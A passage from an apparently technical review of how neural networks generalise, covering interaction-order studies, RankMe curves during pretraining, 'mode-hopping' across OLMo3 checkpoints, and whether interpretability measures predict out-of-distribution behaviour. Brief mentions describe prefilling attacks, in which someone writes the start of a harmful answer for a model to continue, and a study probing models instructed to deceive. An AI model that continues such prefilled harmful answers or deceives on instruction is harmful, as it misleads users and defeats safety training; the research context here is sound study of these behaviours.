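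The Jaccard test scores all interactions of one order together. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, score each interaction separately. They train a second network on the test data and compute the interaction on the same input in both networks. The interaction scores 1 if it has the same sign in both networks and its absolute value exceeds a threshold in both, and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, an interaction of 3 in the original network scores 1 if its value in the second network is 0.8, but 0 if that value is 0.3 or −2.

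Zhang, Ren and Lou applied this test to two copies of VGG-16, an image network, each trained on a different half of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. After 256 epochs, more than 70% of the total effect of single parts generalised, compared with about 33% for interactions between six parts. But the agreement expected by chance may differ with the number of parts. If nearly all single-part effects exceed the threshold in both networks, many will have the same sign by chance. Comparing the networks on randomly paired interactions with the same number of parts would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

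The two halves of the dataset also share its quirks. If most cows in the photographs stand on grass, both networks may learn an interaction between grass and a brown patch. That interaction will score 1, even though it would be misleading for a cow on a beach. The score is therefore evidence only of in-distribution generalisation. An interaction may also be missing from the second network only because that network started from different random weights. Training two networks on the same half would show how often this happens.

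### Simple patterns before complex ones

In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tracked the strength of interactions of each order throughout training.

| Input | Networks | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Images | LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-11, VGG-13, VGG-16 | MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, CUB200-2011 birds, Tiny-ImageNet |
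| Text | BERT-Tiny, BERT-Medium | SST-2 film reviews |
| 3D shapes | DGCNN | ShapeNet |

Before training, most of the strength was in the middle orders. This is expected if every interaction is random noise of the same typical size, because the middle orders contain the most interactions. An input with ten parts has 10 single parts, 45 pairs and 252 groups of five, but only one group of ten. In the first phase of training, the middle and high orders shrank and the low orders grew. In the second phase, the networks learned interactions of gradually rising order, while the gap between training and test loss opened.

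That timing is partly a matter of definition, because the study placed the boundary between the phases at the epoch where the gap began to grow. It is more informative that most networks had almost nothing but the lowest orders just before that epoch. Test accuracy kept rising in the second phase, so the networks were still learning useful patterns as the order rose. He, Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the second phase in two. The test loss first falls more and more slowly, then levels off or rises.

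Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied memorisation by giving 0.17% of the training examples wrong labels. The networks used interactions of much higher order for these examples than for correctly labelled ones. This makes sense because a network can't learn the wrong label for a picture of a 3 from patterns that the picture shares with other 3s. It needs a combination of parts that distinguishes that picture from the others.

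### The 2024 proof

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, derive the second phase mathematically. The argument has three steps:

1. Write the network's output on a partly hidden input as a sum of interactions, each of which switches on when all its parts are visible.
2. Treat training as a linear regression whose targets are the outputs of the finished network. Its interactions, w*, are then the "true" ones to learn.
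3. Add random noise to each switch, with a variance of 2^k σ² for an interaction of order k, and assume that σ² shrinks as training proceeds.

The best weights at a given noise level are

ŵ = (JᵀJ + 2ⁿ D)⁻¹ JᵀJ w*

Here n is the number of parts, J is a table of zeros and ones recording which interactions each masked input switches on, and D is a diagonal matrix of the noise variances. The formula is a regression with a penalty on large weights that grows with order. If there is only one interaction to learn, it reduces to

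ŵ = w* / (1 + 4^k σ²)

| Order | Share learned when σ² = 0.01 | Share learned when σ² = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

High-order patterns are noisier. There is also less evidence for them, because all k parts of a pattern of order k are visible in only one of every 2^k masked inputs.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. It treats the noise terms as independent, although interactions that share parts are computed from some of the same outputs. Ren and colleagues prove the formula for ŵ, but they only check numerically, for several values of n, that low orders lose their advantage as noise falls. They explain the first phase more loosely, as the removal of random initial interactions.

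The predicted distributions matched those of real networks well, including AlexNet, VGG and BERT models. But the calculation takes the finished network's interactions as given and chooses σ² at each epoch to get the best match, so it can't forecast a new run. The study also randomly reset 1 to 5% of the training labels for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the bird photographs to make overfitting more visible. The proof concerns only the order in which interactions are learned. The study acknowledges that the "true" interactions may include overfitted ones, so the proof would apply equally to a network whose high-order interactions were all correct.

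### Decay and spindle shapes

*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that generalisable interactions have a "decay-shaped" distribution, with most of their strength in the lowest orders, while non-generalisable interactions have a "spindle-shaped" one, with most of their strength in the middle orders.

Cheng and colleagues trained VGG-11, VGG-16 and AlexNet on CIFAR-10, bird photographs and Tiny-ImageNet, and BERT-Medium on film reviews. By the time the gap between training and test loss began to grow, the distributions of interaction strength were decay-shaped. The strength that the networks added afterwards had a spindle-shaped distribution. In further tests on ResNet-20, VGG-11 and VGG-16, they added random noise to a trained network's parameters or made small adversarial changes to its inputs. The resulting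 changes in the interactions were also spindle-shaped and grew with the amount of noise.

The noise tests are weak support for the proposal. Random changes tend to produce a spindle because there are more possible interactions in the middle orders, but this doesn't show that every spindle consists of patterns that fail on new data. BERT-Medium was also an exception to the first phase, because it started with very low orders instead of a spindle. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it had already learned simple interactions during pretraining on a large body of text. If so, a spindle at the start is a sign of random weights, and researchers shouldn't expect one when they fine-tune a language model.

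Cheng and colleagues also estimate how much of the strength of a network's interactions is generalisable, by fitting a mixture of the two shapes to the network's measured distribution. They warn that the shapes describe only a general trend, so an interaction in the decay-shaped part may fail to generalise, and one in the spindle-shaped part may generalise.

### What counts as a hidden part?

Hiding part of an input means replacing it with some value, and the choice of value can change the order of an interaction. For example, a function might multiply two inputs, with values 3 and 2. If hiding an input sets it to 0, the output is 0 unless both are visible, so there is one interaction, of order 2 and size 6. If hiding an input sets it to 1, the output is 1 with both hidden, 3 with only the first visible, 2 with only the second visible, and 6 with both visible. The joint interaction is then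 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, and the inputs have separate effects of 2 and 1. Changing only the replacement value has moved more than half of the effect to order 1.

The programme uses several replacements. Ren and colleagues set patches of an early layer's activations to zero in image networks. In BERT, they replace words with its mask token. For 3D shapes, they move the points in a hidden cluster to the cluster's centre, while Zhang, Ren and Lou move them to the centre of the whole object. A claim about order would be more convincing if it held under several replacements.

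The choice of parts also affects the results. Each extra part doubles the number of times the network has to run, so the studies use about ten. For images, Zhang, Ren and Lou divide an early layer into 25 blocks, vary the ten most active and leave the other 15 visible. An effect that the method counts as order 1, meaning it involves a single part, may therefore depend on a combination of one block with several of those 15.

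### Is an interaction a concept?

An interaction sometimes resembles a human concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues give the example of "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs", which together push a model towards the meaning of heavy rain. But Zhou and colleagues say that interactions do not exactly match human concepts. A small ball and a large ball are equally easy for a person to understand, but the large one covers more pixels, so its interaction can have a much higher order.

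A deeper difference is that interactions can reveal which words a model combined, but not how widely the concept behind them applies. For example, a language model might have a single direction for grammatical number that works for every noun. Its interactions would still involve "keys" in one sentence and "teachers" in another, and the list of interactions would not show that both depend on the same encoding. A cross-context probe could detect this shared encoding.

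Matching interactions across inputs is easier when people label the parts, because the same patch position may contain an eye in one picture and hair in another. Zhang, Ren and Lou marked nine parts of the face, such as the nose and the left eye, in 50 photographs of people wearing glasses. The 100 most common interactions covered 83% of the noticeable ones in an average photograph.

### True rules with many parts

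High-order interactions can still generalise well. In sparse parity, for instance, the correct rule depends on several inputs at once. If there are three inputs, all switched on, and an input is hidden by switching it off, the correct rule's interactions are 1 for each single input, −2 for each pair and 4 for all three. A network that learned the rule perfectly would therefore have its largest interaction at the highest order.

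An experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports the same point, although they draw a different conclusion. They trained a small network to output 1 only when every input in a chosen group was on. When the group was small, the network usually learned the rule directly. When it was large, the network first learned a mixture of simpler, low-order interactions, then moved to higher orders and gradually removed the simpler ones. Zhou and colleagues offer this indirect learning as a reason why complex interactions generalise poorly. But the correct rule in this task was itself a high-order interaction, so the low-order ones were errors. The experiment shows that complex rules are hard to learn, but it can't show whether they fail on new data, because the network trained on all 1,024 possible inputs.

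On natural images, an interaction's order helps predict whether it generalises, but is unreliable for any single interaction. In Zhang, Ren and Lou's VGG-16, about a third of the effect at order 6 generalised. Comparing against a second network scores complex rules more fairly, because a true rule with many parts can appear in both networks and score 1. But it requires a second training run on separate data, which would be very expensive for a large language model.

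Comparing existing models takes less compute. Zhang, Ren and Lou compared two pairs of language models, including Qwen2.5-7B and a DeepSeek model of similar size, and found that the models in each pair shared the largest proportion of their interactions at orders 1 and 2. However, they used only predictions where both models' top choice was the same word, which favours agreement. Models trained on overlapping text may also have memorised the same phrases, so a shared interaction is weaker evidence of generalisation here than for two networks trained on separate images.

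## Does generalisation deepen steadily during pretraining?

Probes and sparse autoencoders track particular concepts or features. Researchers have also tried to summarise all of a layer's activations in a single number and plot it across pretraining, hoping to see when a model moves from memorising to generalising. These curves rise and fall, and the models' behaviour on some tests also shifts back and forth.

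### Counting the directions in use

To compute such a summary, researchers run thousands of texts through a checkpoint and collect one activation from each. They find the perpendicular directions along which these activations vary most, and give each direction i a weight pᵢ according to how much they vary along it. The weights add up to 1. RankMe is the exponential of their entropy:

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

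RankMe is roughly the number of directions in use. Two directions with equal weights give a RankMe of 2. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 and RankMe is about 1.38, because the second direction adds little.

Some studies calculate the weights from variances and others from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Variance shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38, but the corresponding singular-value shares of 0.75 and 0.25 give 1.75, so figures from the two versions are not comparable.

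Eigenspectrum decay measures how quickly the variances shrink from the largest to the smallest. In language models, the variance along the i-th direction is roughly proportional to i^−α. With α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth. A larger α means the activations are concentrated in fewer directions, so α usually rises when RankMe falls.

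### Three phases in OLMo and Pythia

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) computed both measures for OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with up to 12 billion. They took the last layer's activation at the final token of each of 15,000 web texts and calculated the weights from variances. The training loss fell almost continuously, but RankMe went through three phases.

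| Phase | RankMe | What happened at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Falls sharply | The learning rate was still rising, and the models produced repetitive text |
| Entropy-seeking | Grows two- to threefold | Predictions came to match short phrases in the training data |
| Compression-seeking | Falls | That match levelled off, and accuracy on trivia questions rose |

Intermediate layers went through the same sequence. The last two phases may repeat, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 showed signs of this late in training.

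To measure memorisation, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a lookup model, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and predicts what followed it there. On the test's trivia questions, 72% of these runs were at most four tokens long, so the lookup model mostly captures short phrases. The rank correlation between the two models' probabilities peaked late in the entropy-seeking phase, then levelled off or dropped slightly.

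Accuracy on SciQ, which has multiple-choice science questions, improved during both of the longer phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer, rose mostly during the compression-seeking phase. Li and colleagues attribute this at least partly to TriviaQA requiring information from a longer stretch of text. The answer format could also explain it, because a model that has only partly learned a fact may pick the right answer from four options before it can write it. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational, and many things change late in training.

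The same phases also appear in a tiny model that only sorts inputs into classes. The model first separates the common classes and spreads its activations over more directions. When it later separates the rare classes, the direction with the most variance gains an even larger share, so RankMe falls. RankMe doesn't fall if all classes are equally common or if the activation has enough entries for all of them. Neither condition holds in language models, because some words are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of entries in the activation. A falling RankMe could therefore be a by-product of word frequencies, without any concept becoming broader.

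RankMe also moved in both directions during post-training. In Tülu 3.1, an assistant with 8 billion parameters, it rose during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did better than before on competition mathematics when it had 16 attempts at each problem, but worse when it had 256. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that its solutions had become less varied. A fall in RankMe therefore accompanied better question answering in pretraining but less varied solutions in post-training.

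More pretraining also doesn't always help a model generalise after fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on one set of conversations, later checkpoints did better on new conversations from that set but worse on a different set. Similarly, in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), an instruction-tuned OLMo-1B model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than a version with less pretraining.

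### A summary of all activations names no concept

RankMe can stay constant while a concept becomes much broader. In the toy network used earlier to illustrate CCGP, truth probes trained on affirmative sentences have 50% accuracy on negated ones at the early checkpoint and 100% at the late one. But the variance is split equally between two directions at both checkpoints, so RankMe stays at 2.

RankMe can also change a lot when nothing the network uses has changed. Suppose one unused direction has 90% of the variance and 100 useful directions share the rest equally. RankMe is then about 2.2, and deleting the unused direction raises it to 100.

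Li and colleagues' ablations suggest that high-variance directions can be dispensable in real models too. Removing the ten directions with the most variance barely changed Pythia-1B's accuracy on SciQ, which went from 0.838 to 0.849. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 0.225, no better than guessing among four answers. Li and colleagues see this as a reason to measure all the directions together. But RankMe still depends heavily on the largest variances, and the model did not need the directions with those variances for this test.

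Other studies have found similar curves. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports a sharp drop, a recovery and a late fall in Pythia-1.4B, using a different measure of dimension. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) found that RankMe rose and then fell in models with 254 million parameters, though at different times in different layers. A model trained on formal logic before any ordinary text had the lowest RankMe in the later phase and averaged 87.4% on 17 simple language tasks, compared with 77.3% for a model without the logic training. Each condition had only one full training run.

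In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models and used singular values to measure the effective rank of the readout's weights. A higher rank usually accompanied a lower loss, whereas the previous result might suggest that a lower rank is better. The trend was loose, as models of the same size with nearly the same loss had ranks from about 40% to 80% of the maximum. Batch size and weight decay strongly affected the rank without a consistent effect on performance. The rank of the final layer's activations varied less, and it didn't reliably predict performance either.

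Effective rank also depends on the inputs used to measure it, so one model can give two quite different curves. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, fine-tuned a language model to forecast time series such as a fluctuating price. Its effective rank fell moderately on time series but collapsed on ordinary text. Neither curve shows which concepts have become broader or narrower.

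### Mode-hopping

Tests of behaviour provide more direct evidence that generalisation doesn't improve steadily. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints of the open models OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). In one test, the prompt contains 32 simple calculations whose correct answers run in order from 1 to 32, followed by one that breaks the sequence. This last question may be 68 − 62, for example, which is 6, while continuing the count would give 33.

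| Training tokens | OLMo3-32B's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2.17 trillion | 81% |
| 2.19 trillion | 0% |
| 2.21 trillion | 81.7% |

Wen and colleagues call these sudden changes mode-hopping. Their six evaluations all set a tempting shallow rule against the answer they count as correct:

| Evaluation | What the model sees | Shallow answer | Answer counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answers | Texts with swapped labels, such as "negative" for a good review | The usual label | The swapped label |
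| Repeated answers | Problems that all have the same answer, such as 83 | 83 again | The solution to the new problem |
| Successive answers | Problems whose answers follow a sequence | The next item in the sequence | The solution to the new problem |
| Truth or plausibility | Obviously true and obviously false claims | Whether a new claim sounds true | Whether it is true |
| Intuition or reasoning | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more | $0.10 for the ball | $0.05 |
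| Hidden identity | 90 to 102 facts about an unnamed historical figure | None defined | Further facts about that person |

The larger models changed back and forth on all six tasks. The smaller ones often kept giving the shallow answer, and OLMo3-7B scored near 0% on one letter-counting task throughout pretraining. Wen and colleagues conclude that scale reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because large models show the same instability on harder tasks.

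The evaluations don't all measure the same kind of generalisation. A model that calls a good review "positive" despite the swapped labels has identified its sentiment but hasn't followed the prompt's convention. The hidden-identity test is also small, with five questions per person. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B identified Adolf Hitler from the facts about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. Each question counts for 20 points, so a single question can't account for a swing that large.

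The test of truth against plausibility is the closest to the earlier work on truth directions. Its examples are claims such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", which is false and also sounds false. These examples fit truth and plausibility equally well, just as simple statements about cities fit both truth and association. The test then uses claims for which truth and plausibility differ. The claim that Mercury's day is longer than its year sounds false but is true, while "Frogs are reptiles" sounds true to many people but is false. Accuracy on such claims jumped up and down during pretraining, so a model that had passed the test could fail it at a later checkpoint.

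### Could the jumps be noise?

Wen and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. Performance on ten ordinary datasets, including sentiment classification, word problems and general knowledge, was stable across the same period. They averaged the results over four random seeds, which changed the examples in the prompts. In every test except the hidden-identity one, they compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so formatting errors could not lower the score.

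Accuracy can jump when a model's preference between two answers changes only slightly. Wen and colleagues therefore also plotted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the shallow one, and the jumps remained. But this measure also changes fastest when the two answers are almost equally likely, so the difference in log probability would better show how much the model had changed.

Another possibility was that the weights fluctuated so much that any single training step could change the result. To test this, Wen and colleagues restored the optimiser's state at a checkpoint and trained for one more step on ordinary data. The answers hardly changed, even at a high learning rate, so instability from step to step is unlikely. However, the checkpoints in the counting example are 20 billion tokens apart, and the change between them could have been gradual.

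Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints often smooths out such fluctuations. Wen and colleagues averaged five consecutive checkpoints along the unstable curves, which made the jumps smaller but did not remove them.

The results mostly contradict the idea, suggested by the word "mode", that the whole model switches at once. Scores on two sets of film reviews with swapped labels had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, and scores on sentiment and topic tasks were almost uncorrelated. Scores on paraphrased versions of the same reviews did rise and fall together. A checkpoint that fails one test may therefore pass another, although results agreed more across datasets in the larger models.

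### Choosing a checkpoint for post-training

Some OLMo3-32B checkpoints were still consistently better than others. Wen and colleagues chose one that did well across the suite, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion. They gave both the same post-training.

After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general training that included some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint scored 53% and the later one 21% on resisting prefilling attacks, in which someone writes the start of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. The earlier checkpoint also did better on both tests than the final checkpoint from pretraining and the one from the next training stage. Additional training improved performance on material like the post-training data, but not on these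 two tests.

The result makes it less likely that the evaluations measure only a quirk of their prompts. But the main comparison uses only two checkpoints, chosen from opposite extremes. To find out how well the evaluations predict post-training results, researchers would need to post-train many checkpoints chosen without regard to their scores.

### Did the representation break?

This study measured behaviour, so it doesn't show what happened to any concept inside the models. Wen and colleagues think of mode-hopping as general circuits competing for limited capacity with shallow ones learned early in training, and recent training data influencing which prevail. They also fine-tuned checkpoints on data such as the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, then asked which city it was. Success varied between checkpoints here too. They conjecture that the representations needed for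 this "might suddenly break or recover", but did not look for them.

Wen and colleagues used activations for a different purpose, to test whether RankMe and other measures of complexity could predict which checkpoints generalise. For each measure, they picked the layer where it correlated best with the probability of correct answers. The average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but random numbers would reach about 0.4 after the same search for the best layer. RankMe correlated positively with generalisation in some layers and negatively in others. Even within one layer, checkpoints that generalised well could have a high or a low RankMe. In an earlier version of the study, they say they have become more sceptical of simple accounts in which a model first absorbs information and then compresses it.

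An experiment by Wen and colleagues supports the idea that recent data matters. They continued training an intermediate checkpoint on three selections of pretraining data. With random data, its results on the counting test kept jumping. It settled on the count when trained on data that had favoured the count in the original run, and on calculation when trained on data that had favoured calculation. The trial was small and used only one evaluation, and it doesn't show whether the data changed the representation of the numbers or only how the model chose an answer.

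The ability to calculate could stay intact while a shallow rule determines the output. Suppose that on every question the calculation adds 5 to the score of the correct answer and counting adds 4 to the score of the next number, so accuracy is 100%. If counting adds 6 at the next checkpoint and 4 again at the one after, accuracy falls to 0% and returns to 100%, although the calculation has not changed. If these are the only two answers, the probability of the correct one goes from 73% to 27% and back.

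Something similar can happen across the layers of a finished model. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) gave language models examples with incorrect labels, which made their answers less accurate. In GPT-J, removing only the attention heads in the late layers restored almost as much accuracy as skipping those layers. The late heads, which carry information over from the examples, were therefore overriding a better answer from earlier layers.

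*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) suggests a similar explanation for deceptive answers, in which late layers change which word the model chooses without erasing the facts. Probes could predict whether a model would answer "True" or "False" under every instruction tested, including an instruction to deceive, though the paper notes that probes can't prove this explanation. Both studies varied the prompt, not the checkpoint, so they show only that the explanation is plausible for mode-hopping.

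A third possibility is that the model treats the prompt as a counting exercise and never does the subtraction, although it still could. Measurements at the failed checkpoint would distinguish these explanations:

| What changed | Probe for the correct answer, original prompt | Same probe, examples shuffled | Removing the components that continue the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The representation needed for subtraction broke | Fails | Fails | Doesn't restore correct answers |
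| The model subtracts, but counting determines the output | Succeeds | Succeeds | Restores correct answers |
| The model no longer subtracts when it sees a count | Fails | Succeeds | May restore correct answers, if removal comes early enough |

Shuffling the examples keeps every calculation but removes the count. Researchers would need to refit the probe at each checkpoint and search every layer, because the encoding may have moved. They would also need a control, such as the same probe on an untrained network, because a flexible probe could learn the subtraction itself.

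Copying activations between checkpoints would help locate the layers where the change occurred. If middle-layer activations from the checkpoint at 2.17 trillion tokens restore correct answers at 2.19 trillion, the change is probably in those layers or earlier ones. If only activations from the last layers help, the change is probably after the middle layers. If copying doesn't restore the answers, the result would be harder to interpret, because the two checkpoints may encode the same information differently.

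To distinguish truth from plausibility, researchers could train a truth probe on many subjects and apply it to the surprising claims, which a probe that has learned plausibility will get wrong. If the probe still separates true claims from false ones at a checkpoint where the model's answers fail, the model still encodes truth. If even a probe refitted on surprising claims fails, the encoding has probably weakened or changed into a form that a linear probe can't detect.

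### How many checkpoints are enough?

Wen and colleagues could see the jumps because OLMo3 has hundreds of public checkpoints. They write that everything "looks great if you only sample a few checkpoints". OLMo3-32B had the ability at 2.17 trillion tokens, had completely lost it at 2.19 trillion, and had it again at 2.21 trillion, so a study's conclusion would have depended on which of these checkpoints it tested.

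If a model failed at one checkpoint in five, at random, a study of three checkpoints would miss every failure about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). A study of ten would still miss them all 11% of the time. If scores fluctuated with no trend, they would still rise steadily across three checkpoints one time in six.

Studies of internal features can miss such swings because they often compare a few widely spaced checkpoints. The last two that Bayazit and colleagues compared in Pythia were 282 billion tokens apart, about 14 times the interval in which OLMo3-32B fell from 81% to 0%. Accuracy on their grammar task was stable and shows no sign of mode-hopping. But a feature that seems to appear or disappear once between two distant checkpoints could have done so several times.

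Sampling several neighbouring checkpoints at each stage of training would reveal jumps in generalisation. If probe transfer is 60%, 62% and 61% at three early checkpoints and 80%, 81% and 79% at three late ones, the concept has probably become broader. If the late figures are 81%, 20% and 82%, the average hides an instability that needs its own explanation. The test inputs also need to include cases where a shallow rule gives a different answer, because the jumps did not appear on the ordinary datasets.

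## Do internal measures predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

Developers can't try a model in every situation it will meet, so they would like to examine its activations on familiar inputs and predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones. A fair test of such a prediction has four steps:

1. Compute the internal measure on familiar inputs.
2. Use it to predict behaviour on inputs that differ from them systematically.
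3. Make a rival prediction from ordinary information, such as the loss, the accuracy on familiar inputs, the model's confidence or its training settings.
4. Run the model on the unfamiliar inputs and see which prediction was closer.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. As with forecasts of grokking, an internal measure is useful only if it predicts better than the rival method. It may sometimes do so, because networks that fit the training data equally well may still generalise differently, as Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat*.

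Researchers may want to predict which of several models will generalise, which unfamiliar inputs one model will get right, or which checkpoint of a training run will do best. A measure that predicts one of these may not predict the others. For example, a question's difficulty helps predict whether a model will answer it correctly, but it can't show which checkpoint is better because it is the same for every checkpoint.

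### Which models will generalise?

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

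| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Valid | Valid | Training |
|)) | Invalid | Invalid | Training |
|)(() | Valid | Invalid | Out-of-distribution test |

Every model was at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so accuracy there could not distinguish between the rules the models had learned. On the new strings, 66 models followed the counting rule every time, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 classified the new strings by their first bracket, a shortcut that would have failed on half of the invalid familiar strings.

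To predict the rule, the study examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much information it takes from each earlier token. It looked for heads that gave clearly different weights, at the end of a familiar string, to positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones than to other positions. A head qualified if it did this in at least 80% of the familiar strings that had both kinds of position. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a qualifying head rejected most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. About a third of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no qualifying head.

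Li and colleagues then compared this prediction with two others, one based only on training settings (number of layers, number of heads and weight decay) and one based on 15 general statistics of the attention weights. The table gives each method's AUROC for identifying the models that followed the nesting rule.

| Information used | Randomly chosen new models | New models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
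|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Qualifying head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Training settings gave the best predictions when the researchers had already seen similar models. These predictions were almost certain to fail in the last column, because the models in each test group had the same depth and weight decay and differed only in random seed and number of heads, which had no significant effect on the rule. More usefully, attention patterns could still distinguish models that the settings could not.

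A second experiment avoided differences in settings by using 79 language models that turn statements into questions and differ essentially only in their random seeds. In the training sentences, moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front always gave the right question. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where only moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Attention heads that attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted which models would move that auxiliary when the rules differed, with an AUROC of 0.76.

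But the models' behaviour didn't seem to depend on these heads. When Li and colleagues replaced the heads' attention with a uniform or average pattern, the probability of the main-clause answer changed by less than one percentage point on average. Training may produce both the rule and the attention pattern without the rule depending on the pattern, or other parts of the network may compensate when the heads are disabled. The pattern helps to predict behaviour either way, but the ablation gives no evidence that the pattern causes that behaviour.

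In the bracket models, making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens weakened the nesting rule in some models and strengthened it in others. The models where it strengthened the rule had heads whose preferred positions depended on how the string ended. Li and colleagues conclude that an attention pattern can predict that a model will follow a rule even when the pattern works against that rule. However, this contrast appeared when they classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they used only familiar strings, as a real forecast would have to, the same change tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types of head.

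The same ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 points on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Ablation tests on familiar inputs can therefore miss components that matter a lot on unfamiliar ones.

### Which inputs will a model get right?

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer individual questions correctly. They started with tasks for which earlier research had proposed at least part of the algorithm the model uses. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits, which requires comparing the price with each limit and combining the results.

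Their first method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model has computed such an intermediate result properly:

1. On familiar questions, find the part of the activation that carries the intermediate result. Copying this part from one question to another should change the answer as the algorithm predicts.
2. Take the same part of the activation from a new question and copy it into several familiar ones.
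3. Score the new question by how often the familiar answers change as they should.

For example, suppose part of the model records whether the price is above the lower limit. If the price in the new question is too low, copying that part's activations from the new question into a familiar question with a price inside the range should change the answer from yes to no. If the answer changes for nine of ten familiar questions, the new question scores 0.9, and the model is likely to answer it correctly.

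The second method, value probing, takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier to predict the intermediate result from the model's activations on familiar questions, then scores a new question by the probability the classifier assigns to the most likely value. A probability of 0.98 suggests that the model has computed a clear result, while 0.55 suggests that it has not.

Huang and colleagues changed the questions in each of five tasks in two ways. They compared their methods with the model's confidence and with probes trained to predict correctness from activations chosen without regard to the algorithm. The table gives the AUROC for one of the two changes per task, using the best version of the confidence score and of the simulation.

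| Task and change | Confidence | Probe on the last token of the prompt | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price within limits, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Who received an object, names in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Facts about people and places, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
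| General knowledge, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, different wording | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

The ordinary probe had scored 0.955 on familiar price questions, and that score did not predict its drop to 0.627. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings. Value probing did much worse and was only occasionally competitive. Confidence was the best method in one setting, the instruction task with longer inputs, where it scored 0.931.

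According to Huang and colleagues, features that the model uses to produce its answers predict behaviour more reliably than features that merely accompany correct answers. But choosing the right features explains only part of the improvement. An ordinary correctness probe on the causal features scored 0.693 on the altered price questions, compared with 0.856 for simulation.

These methods also need the model's activations on the unfamiliar question. Developers could use them to warn users that an answer is probably wrong, but not to predict how a model will behave in a situation nobody has tried. Counterfactual simulation also requires a known algorithm and several extra runs per question. In the table, its lead over confidence was smallest on the last two tasks, where researchers understand the algorithm only partly.

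### When a good description stops working

An account of a model's mechanism can fit familiar inputs and still fail on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to complete strings with 20 types of bracket. They then simplified the attention head in the second layer, as researchers often do to understand a head. They kept only the directions along which the numbers that guide its attention varied most across 1,000 training strings.

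With only four directions left, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original on nearly all strings with familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone relying on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalised.

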